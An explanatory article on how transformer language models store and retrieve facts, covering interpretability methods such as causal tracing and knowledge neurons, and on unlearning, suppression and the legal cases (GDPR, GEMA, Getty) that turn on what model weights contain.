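# Why it matters where a language model stores a fact: editing, removing and auditing knowledge compared with fine-tuning

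## How a language model holds a fact

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given the words "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it computes a probability for every possible next word, and a well-trained model gives most of the probability to "basketball". The model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training has adjusted until the model's predictions fit a very large body of text. The link between Jordan and basketball is somewhere in those numbers, not in a separate database of athletes.

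Language models learn private data, stereotypes and instructions for dangerous work from their training text, and some of the facts they learn go out of date. Training a new model without the unwanted text is expensive, so researchers have developed cheaper approaches. One is to look for the weights that hold a piece of knowledge and change them. Another is fine-tuning, which here means training the model further on a small set of examples so that it doesn't give the unwanted answer. Whether knowing the location helps depends on how a model holds a fact and how the fact gets from the weights to the answer.

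### From words to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand or several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this passage as a residual stream: every token has one running vector, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. For one token at one layer,

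new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. A head scores the relevance of the current token and every token before it, mixes their vectors in proportion to those scores, transforms the mixture with its own weights and adds the result to the current token's vector. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) layer works on each token separately.

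After the last layer, the model uses the final vector to score every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, researchers can split the score for "basketball" into contributions from each head and each MLP layer. Much of the work on locating facts relies on splitting scores this way.

### The MLP layer as a memory

MLP layers make up about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights. If the running vector has *d* numbers, an MLP layer has 8*d*² weights and the attention beside it 4*d*². Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read them. An MLP layer consists of thousands of neurons, and each neuron *i* has two fixed vectors, a key *k*ᵢ and a value vector *v*ᵢ. The layer multiplies the incoming vector *x* with each key and passes the product through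 a simple function *f*, which in the model they studied turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, *m*ᵢ = *f*(*x* · *k*ᵢ). The layer's output, leaving out a constant term, is

output = *m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ + … + *m*ₙ*v*ₙ.

A neuron's key determines when the neuron activates, and its value vector is what the neuron then adds to the residual stream. Both are fixed weights, so only the activations change from one input to the next.

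Geva and colleagues studied what the keys respond to by taking 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and collecting the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. One key responded to text about television shows, another to military passages ending in "base" or "bases". The value vectors were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, up to 3.5% of them pointed most strongly to the word that followed the passage that most activated their key. This share is small but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. In the lower layers the agreement was close to zero, possibly because vectors there do not yet line up with the vocabulary.

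A language model normally holds a fact in a sum of many small terms *m*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, rather than in one neuron whose key matches "Michael Jordan" and whose value vector means "basketball". *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) uses roughly this one-neuron picture as an idealised case, with a single internal feature for Jordan whose connections encode the facts about him. In the 2020 study, however, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single neuron in it. Models also represent more features than they have neurons, so one neuron serves many unrelated purposes.

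### One fact, from name to answer

In 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team traced information about athletes' sports through Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights. They used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

Many people share each name, so neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies the player. Attention in the first two layers combines the names by copying information about "Michael" into the running vector at "Jordan". At this point the vector contains little more than the two names, and the sport is hard to read from it.

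The MLP layers then do the lookup. The team applied a probe, a simple classifier that reads a fact from a model's internal states, to the vector at the last token of the name. By layer 6, the probe picked the right sport for about 90% of the athletes. Accuracy fell only slightly when the team cancelled the contribution of every attention head from layer 2 onwards, so this step hardly depends on attention. The probe could still recover the sport fairly accurately when the model received only a name, so the vector at "Jordan" encodes basketball even if the text never asks about sport.

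Finally, a handful of later attention heads, above all one in layer 16, carry the sport to the end of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction. They attend from the final token back to the name and raise the score of the sport represented there. The team replaced this whole extraction step with one fixed linear map, built from the weights of the layer 16 head and the vocabulary, and the model still classified 98% of the athletes correctly.

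That evidence covers only three sports and one model, but Geva, Bastings and colleagues had earlier found the same sequence with many kinds of facts in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). They ran about 1,200 factual prompts through each of two models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, and translated the running vector at the subject's last token into vocabulary words. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's vector at layer 22 gave words such as "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". The early MLP layers supplied most of this information. Cancelling ten of them in a row in GPT-2 cut the share of subject-related words by about 88%, while cancelling attention over the same layers cut it by less than 30%.

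The study also shows how the model selects one of the subject's attributes. Information about the relation ("plays the sport of") reaches the final token first. Information from the subject follows in the middle and upper layers, and when the researchers blocked that transfer, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Before extraction, the right answer ranked about thousandth on average among the words in the subject's vector, so the later layers select it rather than just pass it along. In GPT-2, attention delivered the answer to the final token in 68.2% of the prompts and MLP layers in 31.3%, with some overlap.

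Attention layers also store some facts, as well as moving information between tokens. In 30% of the GPT-2 cases where attention extracted the answer, a head's own weights already linked the subject to the attribute. How much knowledge sits outside the MLP layers seems to vary with the model's design. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that factual associations in Qwen models depend more on attention than on MLP layers. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that several independent mechanisms each add to the right answer's score, and that their sum determines the model's answer.

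The outline holds in newer models. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested 2,000 facts each in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. On average, the subject's vector needed no further processing after about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. Each fact usually passed through several layers, though, and most had a backup route.

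### Holding a fact without retrieving it

If the lookup happens at the name and the extraction happens later, a model can hold a fact and still fail to produce it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) give an example in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. They trained two copies of a small model on invented countries and capitals. One copy was first trained on a set of practice facts written only as plain statements, and the other on the same facts written in five forms, including questions and commands. Both copies then received identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements. Both completed "The capital of X is" correctly more than 99% of the time. On "- Capital of X:", a form absent from all the training, the first copy scored 0% and the second 97.7%. The first copy still scored 0% after four times as much training on the new facts.

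The failing copy did hold the capitals. Jang and colleagues replaced one internal state, the running vector just before the answer, with the one that the successful wording produces, and accuracy on the failing wording rose from 0% to 96.3%. With a state taken from a question about a different country, it reached 95.1%. That state could not have supplied the right capital, so the capital must have come from the model's own weights. The reverse swap lowered accuracy on the successful wording from 99.7% to 2.3%. These are small models and artificial facts, and the gap depends on earlier training. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered the unfamiliar form correctly 60% of the time without any intervention.

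Much larger models show a milder version of the problem. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without writing out intermediate reasoning. The researchers screened out facts that were easy to guess, but the original passage may still have made some answers guessable, which would inflate the first figure. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports a different kind of failure in three models that take images as input, which could not use the early MLP lookup of the language models they were built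 on.

The distinction between holding a fact and retrieving it is not always clear. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) searched for small sets of neurons and attention heads that matter for one fact in one question format. For countries' official languages in the model OLMo-2-7B, disabling such a set cut accuracy in the targeted format by 29–89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by no more than 8%. Elhelo and colleagues conclude that a model encodes a fact separately for different tasks. The results might also fit a model that stores the fact once but retrieves it through separate, fact-specific components for each task. In either case, a change that works for one question format may not affect another.

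### What training does to the weights

A model begins with random weights. During pretraining, developers have it predict each next token in an enormous amount of text. The loss, a measure of error, is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The training procedure calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, makes those changes and moves on to the next batch of text. A sentence about Jordan and basketball changes a great many weights slightly, and thousands of such sentences build up the lookup and the extraction together, without anyone choosing where the fact is stored.

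Fine-tuning uses the same procedure on a finished model, with far fewer examples. It can add facts, as it did with the invented capitals, and it can change how a model retrieves facts it already holds. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) points out that in most fine-tuning the loss depends only on the final output. The loss therefore does not specify what should happen inside the model. Suppose the examples train a model to answer "I don't know" when asked for Jordan's sport. The loss falls equally whether the MLP layers stop adding "basketball" at the name, the later heads stop extracting it, or a new reaction to the question outweighs it.

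### Suppression, overwriting and removal

*Suppression* means that the model no longer gives the unwanted answer but its weights still hold what is needed to produce it. The model stops answering "basketball", yet its MLP layers may still write the sport into the vector at "Jordan". Or the change may have altered some keys, so that their neurons stay inactive while the value vectors remain intact. Suppression can also occur without any change to the weights. Ferrando (2024) and three co-authors found directions in a model's internal states that mark whether it can recall facts about a person or a film. Steering along these directions made the model refuse questions about entities it did recognise, but the answers are available again once the steering stops.

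*Overwriting* replaces the old fact with a different one. The lookup at "Jordan" now supplies "baseball" instead of "basketball", so the model completes the sentence with "baseball". But the model can give the same answer when the old fact is only suppressed, because the residual stream is a sum, and a strong new term for "baseball" can outweigh a remaining term for "basketball".

*Removal* means that the weights no longer hold the link between Jordan and basketball. Rewording the question or adjusting the model's internal states does not bring the link back, and restoring it takes as much training as teaching the model the sport of an athlete it has never encountered. After removal, the model may decline to answer, or it may guess, and because there are only a few popular sports, it will sometimes guess basketball.

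## What people want changed in a model, and what would count as done

Some people only want a model to stop giving a certain answer, and suppressing that answer would satisfy them. Others object to the model holding the information at all, or worry that somebody will extract it. How thoroughly the information must be removed from the weights depends on which of these concerns a person has, and European courts and regulators have begun to rule on the difference between suppression and removal.

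### Outdated facts and false statements

A model learns nothing about events after its training text ends. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 with a model whose training text mostly ended in 2021, so its weights still linked the British throne to Elizabeth II, who had died that September. Someone who asks who the monarch is wants the current name, and blocking the old one would leave them without an answer. The old name is still worth keeping in the weights, because the model needs it for questions about the years before 2022.

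False statements about people can do much more damage. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The reply correctly gave his home town and the number and gender of his children, but the crimes were invented.

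Article 16 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected without undue delay. The Austrian privacy group noyb used this right in a complaint against OpenAI in April 2024. Noyb's founder, Max Schrems, told Fortune (2024) that he was the unnamed public figure in the complaint. He had asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT giving a wrong date of birth for him, and OpenAI had told him this was impossible. *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (noyb, 2024) quotes OpenAI's explanation that factual accuracy "remains an area of active research".

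OpenAI offered blocking instead. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre records that OpenAI's privacy policy warned "we may not be able to correct the inaccuracy in every instance" and suggested that people ask for their personal information to be removed from ChatGPT's output. Noyb objected that correction and deletion are separate rights and that OpenAI cannot choose between them on a person's behalf. Schrems, a public figure, wanted ChatGPT to stop giving a wrong birthday, but a block on his name would also have hidden everything true about his work.

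Correction is hard partly because the false statement may not be stored anywhere. A model that has learned Schrems's name but not his birthday can still produce a plausible date. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of methods for removing knowledge, that such inventions come from tangled associations in the weights rather than from a particular training example that a developer could delete.

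Noyb filed a second complaint, about Holmen, in March 2025. By then OpenAI had updated ChatGPT to search the web when asked about people, and it no longer called him a murderer. Noyb argued that the false data might still be inside the model and asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to fine-tune it. But fine-tuning may only suppress the statement, leaving the false data in the model.

### Personal data and the right to erasure

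In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it began to output passages of its training text instead, some of them with real people's contact details. Those people might well want the details removed, and Article 17 of the GDPR gives them a right to erasure on certain grounds, such as when they withdraw their consent or when a company processed the data unlawfully. The right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression.

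Whether this right extends to a model's weights depends on whether the weights contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, took up the question at Ireland's request. In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the regulators agreed that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reproduce it. Information that the model gets wrong can count too. A model trained on personal data is anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if two things are both very unlikely for every person in the data:

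- that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain it by asking the model questions, on purpose or by accident.

Regulators are to judge this case by case, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Cost, time and available technology count, so a model could pass today and fail once extraction becomes cheaper. A model that only a company's employees can use may need less testing than one released to the public.

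Blocking alone would rarely pass this test, because the EDPB wants regulators to consider direct access to the model, and a website filter doesn't stop someone who has the weights. The EDPB still lists filters, along with techniques that "remove or suppress" personal data after training, among the measures that can help a company argue that its interest in using the data outweighs the risk to the people concerned.

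If a company trained a model on personal data unlawfully, regulators can fine the company or order it to erase part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, but they must weigh whether the order is proportionate and may consider that the company could retrain the model. A company that can show its model is anonymous avoids most of these measures, because the GDPR then no longer applies to the model's operation. Developers therefore have a good reason to want to remove personal data in a way they can prove worked, though the EDPB does not prescribe a technique.

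### Copyrighted text and the question of copies

Two courts ruled within a week of each other in November 2025 on whether a model's weights contain copies of the works it was trained on.

In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics in response to simple prompts. The Regional Court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models" (translated by Taylor Wessing, 2025) and said it did not need to decide how memorisation works in detail. According to HLC's summary, it makes no difference that the model stores the lyrics as probability values. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, explains that the court counted two separate acts of copying, one inside the model and one when ChatGPT delivers the lyrics to a user.

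In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. By the end of the trial, Getty had withdrawn its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and had dropped its claim about the model's outputs after Stability blocked the relevant prompts (SCL, *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*). The judge still had to decide whether the model was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. She held that it was not, writing that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of patterns and features learned in training (quoted in Wiggin, 2025).

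The two rulings, which The Decoder describes as directly contradictory, do conflict in their reasoning, but the judges had different evidence. Getty acknowledged that the weights do not store its pictures, as Chambers notes, whereas in the Munich case anyone could get the lyrics by asking the model for them. The London judge therefore didn't have to decide whether a model that can reproduce a work word for word contains a copy of it. The legal questions also differed, because the London court applied a British statute on importing and dealing in infringing articles, while the Munich court applied a broad European concept of reproduction. In the United States, the judge in Kadrey v. Meta, a case about books, considered memorisation only as a possible harm to the market and did not analyse whether weights are copies, according to Taylor Wessing.

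Neither European case is over. HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the German case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that the Regional Court ruled for GEMA again in July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno, which has to pay damages. The judges compared Suno's model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which loses some detail but still counts as a copy, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Getty obtained permission to appeal in December 2025, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* gives November 2026 as the hearing date. According to Tobitt (2025), Getty now argues that an "infringing copy" need not involve an actual copy. The Court of Appeal could therefore decide for either side without settling what the weights contain.

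The EU's highest court may also rule on liability for what a model outputs. One of its advisers has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model reproduces news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

Blocking was enough to end one of Getty's claims, but it would not satisfy the Munich court, which ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. The court accepted that training data is hard to remove from a finished model. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that developers may have to combine output filters with licences or with retraining for future versions. A licence might suit the rights holders best. GEMA complains in *Europe’s first landmark ruling on AI* that OpenAI should have acquired the rights, and a paid licence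 would require no change to the weights.

### Stereotypes, hazardous knowledge and audits

When OpenAI tested GPT-3 in 2020, it found that for 83% of 388 occupations, the model was more likely to follow the occupation's name with a male word than a female one. Filtering a model's output can block some offensive language, such as slurs, but stereotypes can still affect the model's decisions. If a model ranks a woman's job application lower and gives a polite reason, a filter has much less to detect.

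The people who want hazardous knowledge removed from a model are mostly not the ones using it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with additional classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This screening is useful as long as the classifiers work and Anthropic keeps the model's weights private. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the classifiers. Shankar and colleagues warn that a cleverly worded prompt is sometimes enough to extract dangerous information from a model, and that a determined attacker with the weights can also recover knowledge the developer has tried to remove.

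Other people first want to know what a model holds. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, as CPO Magazine summarises it, companies have to tell people on request what data they hold about them and where it came from. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik asked OpenAI for this information and complained to the Polish regulator in 2023. He never got a comprehensible answer, and at one point OpenAI tried to comply by blocking ChatGPT from generating anything about him, which Olejnik calls "an obvious misunderstanding". For an audit, blocking is worse than doing nothing, because it leaves the weights unchanged and removes the easiest way to find out what the model can say.

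### Three standards of "done"

These requests call for different tests. The least demanding is an *output standard*, which requires that the unwanted answer no longer appear in ordinary use. A developer can check this by asking many differently worded questions, and a model can pass by suppressing the answer even if it still stores it.

Under a *recovery standard*, people must also be unable to get the answer back by rewording the question, manipulating the model's internal states or training it further. If a model that never held a set of facts needs 1,000 training examples to learn them, but a model that supposedly lost them needs only 20, most of the knowledge was still in the second model. Only removal fully meets this standard. In practice, a developer might accept less if recovery is too difficult for the people likely to attempt it.

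The *retraining standard* compares the changed model with a retrained reference model, one that never saw the unwanted data. Write *D* for the original training text, *F* for the forget set (the part to be lost), *A* for the training procedure and *U* for the procedure that is supposed to undo the effect of *F*. The standard is then

*U*(*A*(*D*), *F*) ≈ *A*(*D* without *F*).

The sign ≈ means that the models *U* produces should be statistically hard to tell apart from those that retraining produces. An exact match isn't possible, since even two retrainings start from different random weights. Researchers can test for this similarity properly only when they have the resources to train the reference model.

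The retraining standard is the strictest for removing the influence of particular data, but it doesn't guarantee that a piece of knowledge is gone. If the forget set is one newspaper article about Michael Jordan, the reference model will still have learned about basketball from thousands of other articles. A reference model trained without any documents about Holmen could still invent a crime for him. And a model that never saw a recipe for a weapon may be able to work out parts of it from ordinary chemistry. In each case, a changed model could match its reference perfectly and still give the answer someone wanted to prevent.

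| What someone wants | Standard needed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An outdated fact replaced | Output, with the new fact supplied | The old fact does no harm in the weights |
| A false statement about a person stopped | Output; recovery if the weights are public | The harm comes from people reading it, and the correct facts should stay available |
| Personal data erased | Recovery; retraining if the person objects to any use of the data | The EDPB's test is whether anyone can obtain the data by reasonable means |
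| Copyrighted text taken out | Output on the London view, recovery on the Munich view | The courts disagree on whether the weights hold copies |
| Stereotypes and slurs gone | Output for slurs; for stereotypes, output tested on decisions as well as wording | A biased decision may contain no offensive word |
| Hazardous knowledge gone | Recovery | Some attackers will make an effort to get it back |
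| A record of what the model knows | None of the three | The aim is to find knowledge, and blocking hides it |

Shankar and colleagues match motives to standards somewhat differently. They define their middle level by how much the model's internal traces of the knowledge have weakened, whereas the recovery standard measures how much effort it takes to get the knowledge back. They consider suppression sufficient for copyrighted text. That fits someone who only wants to stop a chatbot from reciting the text, but it would not satisfy the Munich court. For hazardous knowledge, they call for equivalence with a retrained model. That seems to be the wrong target, because safety depends on how much work an attacker has to do, and the retrained model might itself make that work easy. None of the families of methods they reviewed achieves this equivalence yet.

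### Leaving the weights alone, or starting again

A developer who only has to meet the output standard may not need to change the weights. An output filter checks the model's answer, and sometimes the question, and blocks anything that is on a list or that a classifier flags. Developers can install one in hours and remove it if it causes trouble, without affecting the rest of the model's knowledge.

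Filters can block too much, though. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write "David Mayer", a name thousands of people share. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. ChatGPT also refused to write the name of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after it falsely described him as a convicted criminal. That block may well have been deliberate, but it also kept ChatGPT from saying that Hood had helped expose the crime.

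Instructions take even less work. The developer starts every conversation with text that lists what the model should avoid or which facts it should use. This works well for a handful of corrections, but users can sometimes get a model to ignore its instructions. The method is poorly suited to secrets. An instruction not to reveal someone's address either omits the address, so the model must recognise it unaided, or includes it, so a user may get the model to repeat the instruction.

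Retrieval works best for outdated facts. A search program finds current documents and places them in the model's input, where attention can copy the answer from them. When a monarch dies, someone updates one document, every later answer can draw on it, and users can check the source. Retrieval doesn't change the weights, so the old fact remains there and may resurface if the search fails or the model relies more on what it learned in training than on the document. Retrieval can also help with false statements about people, as in Holmen's case, but only if the search finds something accurate about them.

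Only full retraining meets the retraining standard by design. The developer deletes the unwanted text and trains a new model on what is left. Shankar and colleagues call this computationally infeasible for models with billions of weights, which is fair for individual requests. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million hours of processor time to train, which would cost more than $60 million at two dollars an hour. The developer also has to find every copy and paraphrase of the unwanted text, and then repeat the fine-tuning and safety tests that followed the original training.

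Developers train new models regularly anyway, so they could collect deletion requests and apply them to the next one at little extra cost. But the people who made the requests would have to wait. Under the GDPR a company normally has one month to act on a request, or three in complicated cases, and a new model may take longer. This delay is a large part of the case for changing the finished model. However, RC Trust's *When language models remember too much* describes a talk in which the computer scientist Ivan Habernal warned that unlearning can alter a model's behaviour elsewhere, including its safety. Retraining avoids that problem, but it does not change copies of an older model that people have already downloaded.

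## Finding where a fact is held

Before researchers can change a fact where a model stores it, they have to find that place among billions of weights. Most methods record or alter the model's internal activity while it completes a sentence about the fact. Some identify single neurons, and others identify a whole layer at one particular word. Because the methods measure different things, a place that matters by one measure may hardly matter by another.

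### Scoring individual neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that store facts in BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks. Their version has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. For the prompt "The capital of Ireland is ___", their method scores each neuron by how much it contributes to the probability that BERT fills the blank with "Dublin".

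Suppose a neuron has activation *a* when BERT reads this sentence. The researchers set the activation to zero and raise it to *a* in small steps. At each step they calculate the gradient, the rate at which the probability of "Dublin" changes as the activation changes. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is *x*, and *P*′ is its gradient, the neuron's attribution score is

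Attr = *a* × ∫₀¹ *P*′(α*a*) dα.

Here α runs from 0 (neuron off) to 1 (normal activation). Dai and colleagues approximated the integral by averaging the gradient over 20 steps. The gradient at the normal activation alone could be misleading. If BERT is already almost certain of "Dublin", making a neuron slightly more active barely changes the probability, even if that neuron is the main reason for the prediction. For one neuron, the integral equals *P*(*a*) − *P*(0). For example, if the probability of "Dublin" were 0.70 normally and 0.50 with the neuron off, the score would be 0.20.

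A neuron can score highly because it responds to the words "The capital of", or to a sentence structure that calls for a place name, rather than to anything about Ireland. Dai and colleagues therefore wrote each fact in several ways, with an average of between eight and nine wordings per relation. For each wording, they kept the neurons that scored more than 20% of the highest score. They then kept only the neurons shared by more than 70% of the wordings, and called these knowledge neurons.

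Across 27,738 facts, "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" found an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, mostly in BERT's top layers. The average is low partly because the paper adjusted its 70% threshold for each relation until the average was between two and five. The overlaps between facts are more informative. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared only 0.09. Some of the neurons therefore seem to be tied to a relation, such as "capital of", rather than to a single fact, such as Ireland's capital.

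### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), worked with whole internal states instead of single neurons. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally, and the researchers record all its internal states.
2. In the damaged run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, so the model can no longer reliably tell which building the sentence is about.
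3. In the restored run, they damage the input in the same way but replace one internal state, such as the running vector at one token after one layer, with its copy from the clean run. The model then continues from there.

The indirect effect of a state is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the damaged run. Suppose the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.60 in the clean run, 0.05 in the damaged run and 0.35 after the researchers restore the vector at the last token of "Space Needle". The indirect effect is 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30. Restoring this one vector recovers slightly more than half of the 0.55 lost to the noise. Researchers repeat the restored run for every token and layer to map where restoration helps most.

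Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoration helped most at the end of the sentence in the last layers and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The first result is unsurprising because the model is about to give its answer there. At the last subject token, restoring the vector after layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only MLP outputs there brought back up to 6.6 points, and restoring only attention outputs brought back 1.6.

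The running vector is a sum, so restoring it after layer 15 also restores everything that earlier layers added, and the result doesn't show that layer 15 holds the facts. To find out which layers do the lookup, Meng and colleagues restored the vector at one layer but froze the later MLP outputs at the same token in their damaged state. Restoring the vector at the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring it at higher layers still mostly worked. Freezing attention outputs made no such difference. This suggests that an early vector identifies the Space Needle and that the middle MLP layers use it to look up Seattle.

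Dai and colleagues found knowledge neurons near the top of BERT, whereas causal tracing points to the middle of GPT-2 XL. Dai and colleagues scored neurons at the blank, where BERT predicts the answer, while the middle-layer effect in GPT-2 XL appears at the subject. Both results could be right if a model looks up a fact at the subject and extracts it later, although Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) regard them as contradictory in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* Later experiments found that tracing is also a poor guide to which layer to edit.

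### Probes and path patching

A probe shows at which layer a fact becomes readable. To find where a model recalls athletes' sports, a researcher collects the running vectors at the last token of many athletes' names and labels each with the right sport. A simple probe learns one set of weights *w* and one constant *b* per sport, calculates

score for a sport = *w* · *x* + *b*

for each vector *x*, and picks the sport with the highest score. The researcher tests the probe on athletes it hasn't encountered and repeats the process at every layer. Google DeepMind's team probed Pythia 2.8B in this way.

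Testing on new athletes prevents the probe from succeeding by memorising names, but the probe may still use cues such as first names common among baseball players. Comparing its accuracy with that of a probe at the first layer, before any lookup, helps rule this out. Niu and colleagues warn that it is often unclear whether a probing result describes the language model or just the classifier trained on top of it. A probe also can't show whether the model uses the information.

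Researchers can also restrict a probe to a few neurons to test how widely a feature is spread across a model's neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes such tests for more than 100 features in seven models. Early layers represented many features through combinations of neurons, while some neurons in middle layers seemed dedicated to a single higher-level feature.

Path patching tests whether one part of the model uses what another part produces. It needs two prompts, for example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and the same sentence about the baseball player Babe Ruth. The researcher records both runs, then repeats the Jordan run with a change to the input of one attention head that normally carries the sport to the end of the sentence. In that input, the researcher replaces what one MLP layer added for Jordan with what the same layer added for Ruth. Every other part of the model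 receives its usual input. If "baseball" becomes more likely, the MLP layer supplies at least some of the information about the sport to this head. Repeating the test for each MLP layer shows which ones the head depends on.

Causal tracing with frozen MLP outputs is a coarser version of this, because it blocks many routes at once. Testing routes one at a time quickly becomes compute-intensive. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, limited one search to 1,000 neurons and still had up to 500,000 possible connections per sentence. They estimated each connection's strength from gradients instead of patching the connections one by one.

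### Reading value vectors as words

Researchers can also examine a neuron without giving the model a prompt. A neuron's value vector is as long as the running vector, so they can score the vocabulary with it just as the model does with its final vector:

score for a word = *u* · *v*,

where *v* is the value vector and *u* is the vector that the model uses to score that word at the output. The highest-scoring words suggest what the neuron adds to the residual stream. With this method, which is called vocabulary projection, a researcher could search the whole model for neurons that promote "basketball".

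It works poorly in the lower layers, as Geva and colleagues found, perhaps because later layers still transform what a neuron adds there. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic developed the J-lens to correct for this, and present it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Elie's *J-space, open models* describes how to calculate it. A researcher slightly changes the running vector at one layer, records how the vector at the final layer moves, and averages the result over many positions and texts. This gives a matrix *J* for the layer, and the score becomes *u* · (*Jv*).

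The sign of a neuron's activation matters too. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post from Anthropic's Fellows programme, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The activation is negative in both cases, so the neuron adds the opposite of its value vector. Someone who checked only the words that the value vector promotes could miss "John". An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention the name either.

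Vocabulary projection shows which words a neuron can promote, but not when the neuron is active or whether the model's answer depends on it. A neuron that promotes "basketball" might do so only in text about arenas. Researchers therefore need to combine vocabulary projection with a method that measures the neuron's effect on a particular answer.

### How much a few neurons explain

When Dai and colleagues switched off a fact's knowledge neurons, the probability of the right answer fell by 29% on average, and when they doubled the neurons' activations, it rose by 31%. For comparison, they switched off a similar number of neurons chosen only for being highly active, and the probability fell by just 1.5%.

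The knowledge neurons also responded to new text from the web. Their average activation was 0.485 when a sentence mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and the answer was blanked out. It was 0.019 in text selected only for mentioning the first part. The neurons are clearly connected to the facts. But the 29% drop is relative, so a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43 and BERT might well still answer "Dublin", which means much of what supports the answer must be somewhere else.

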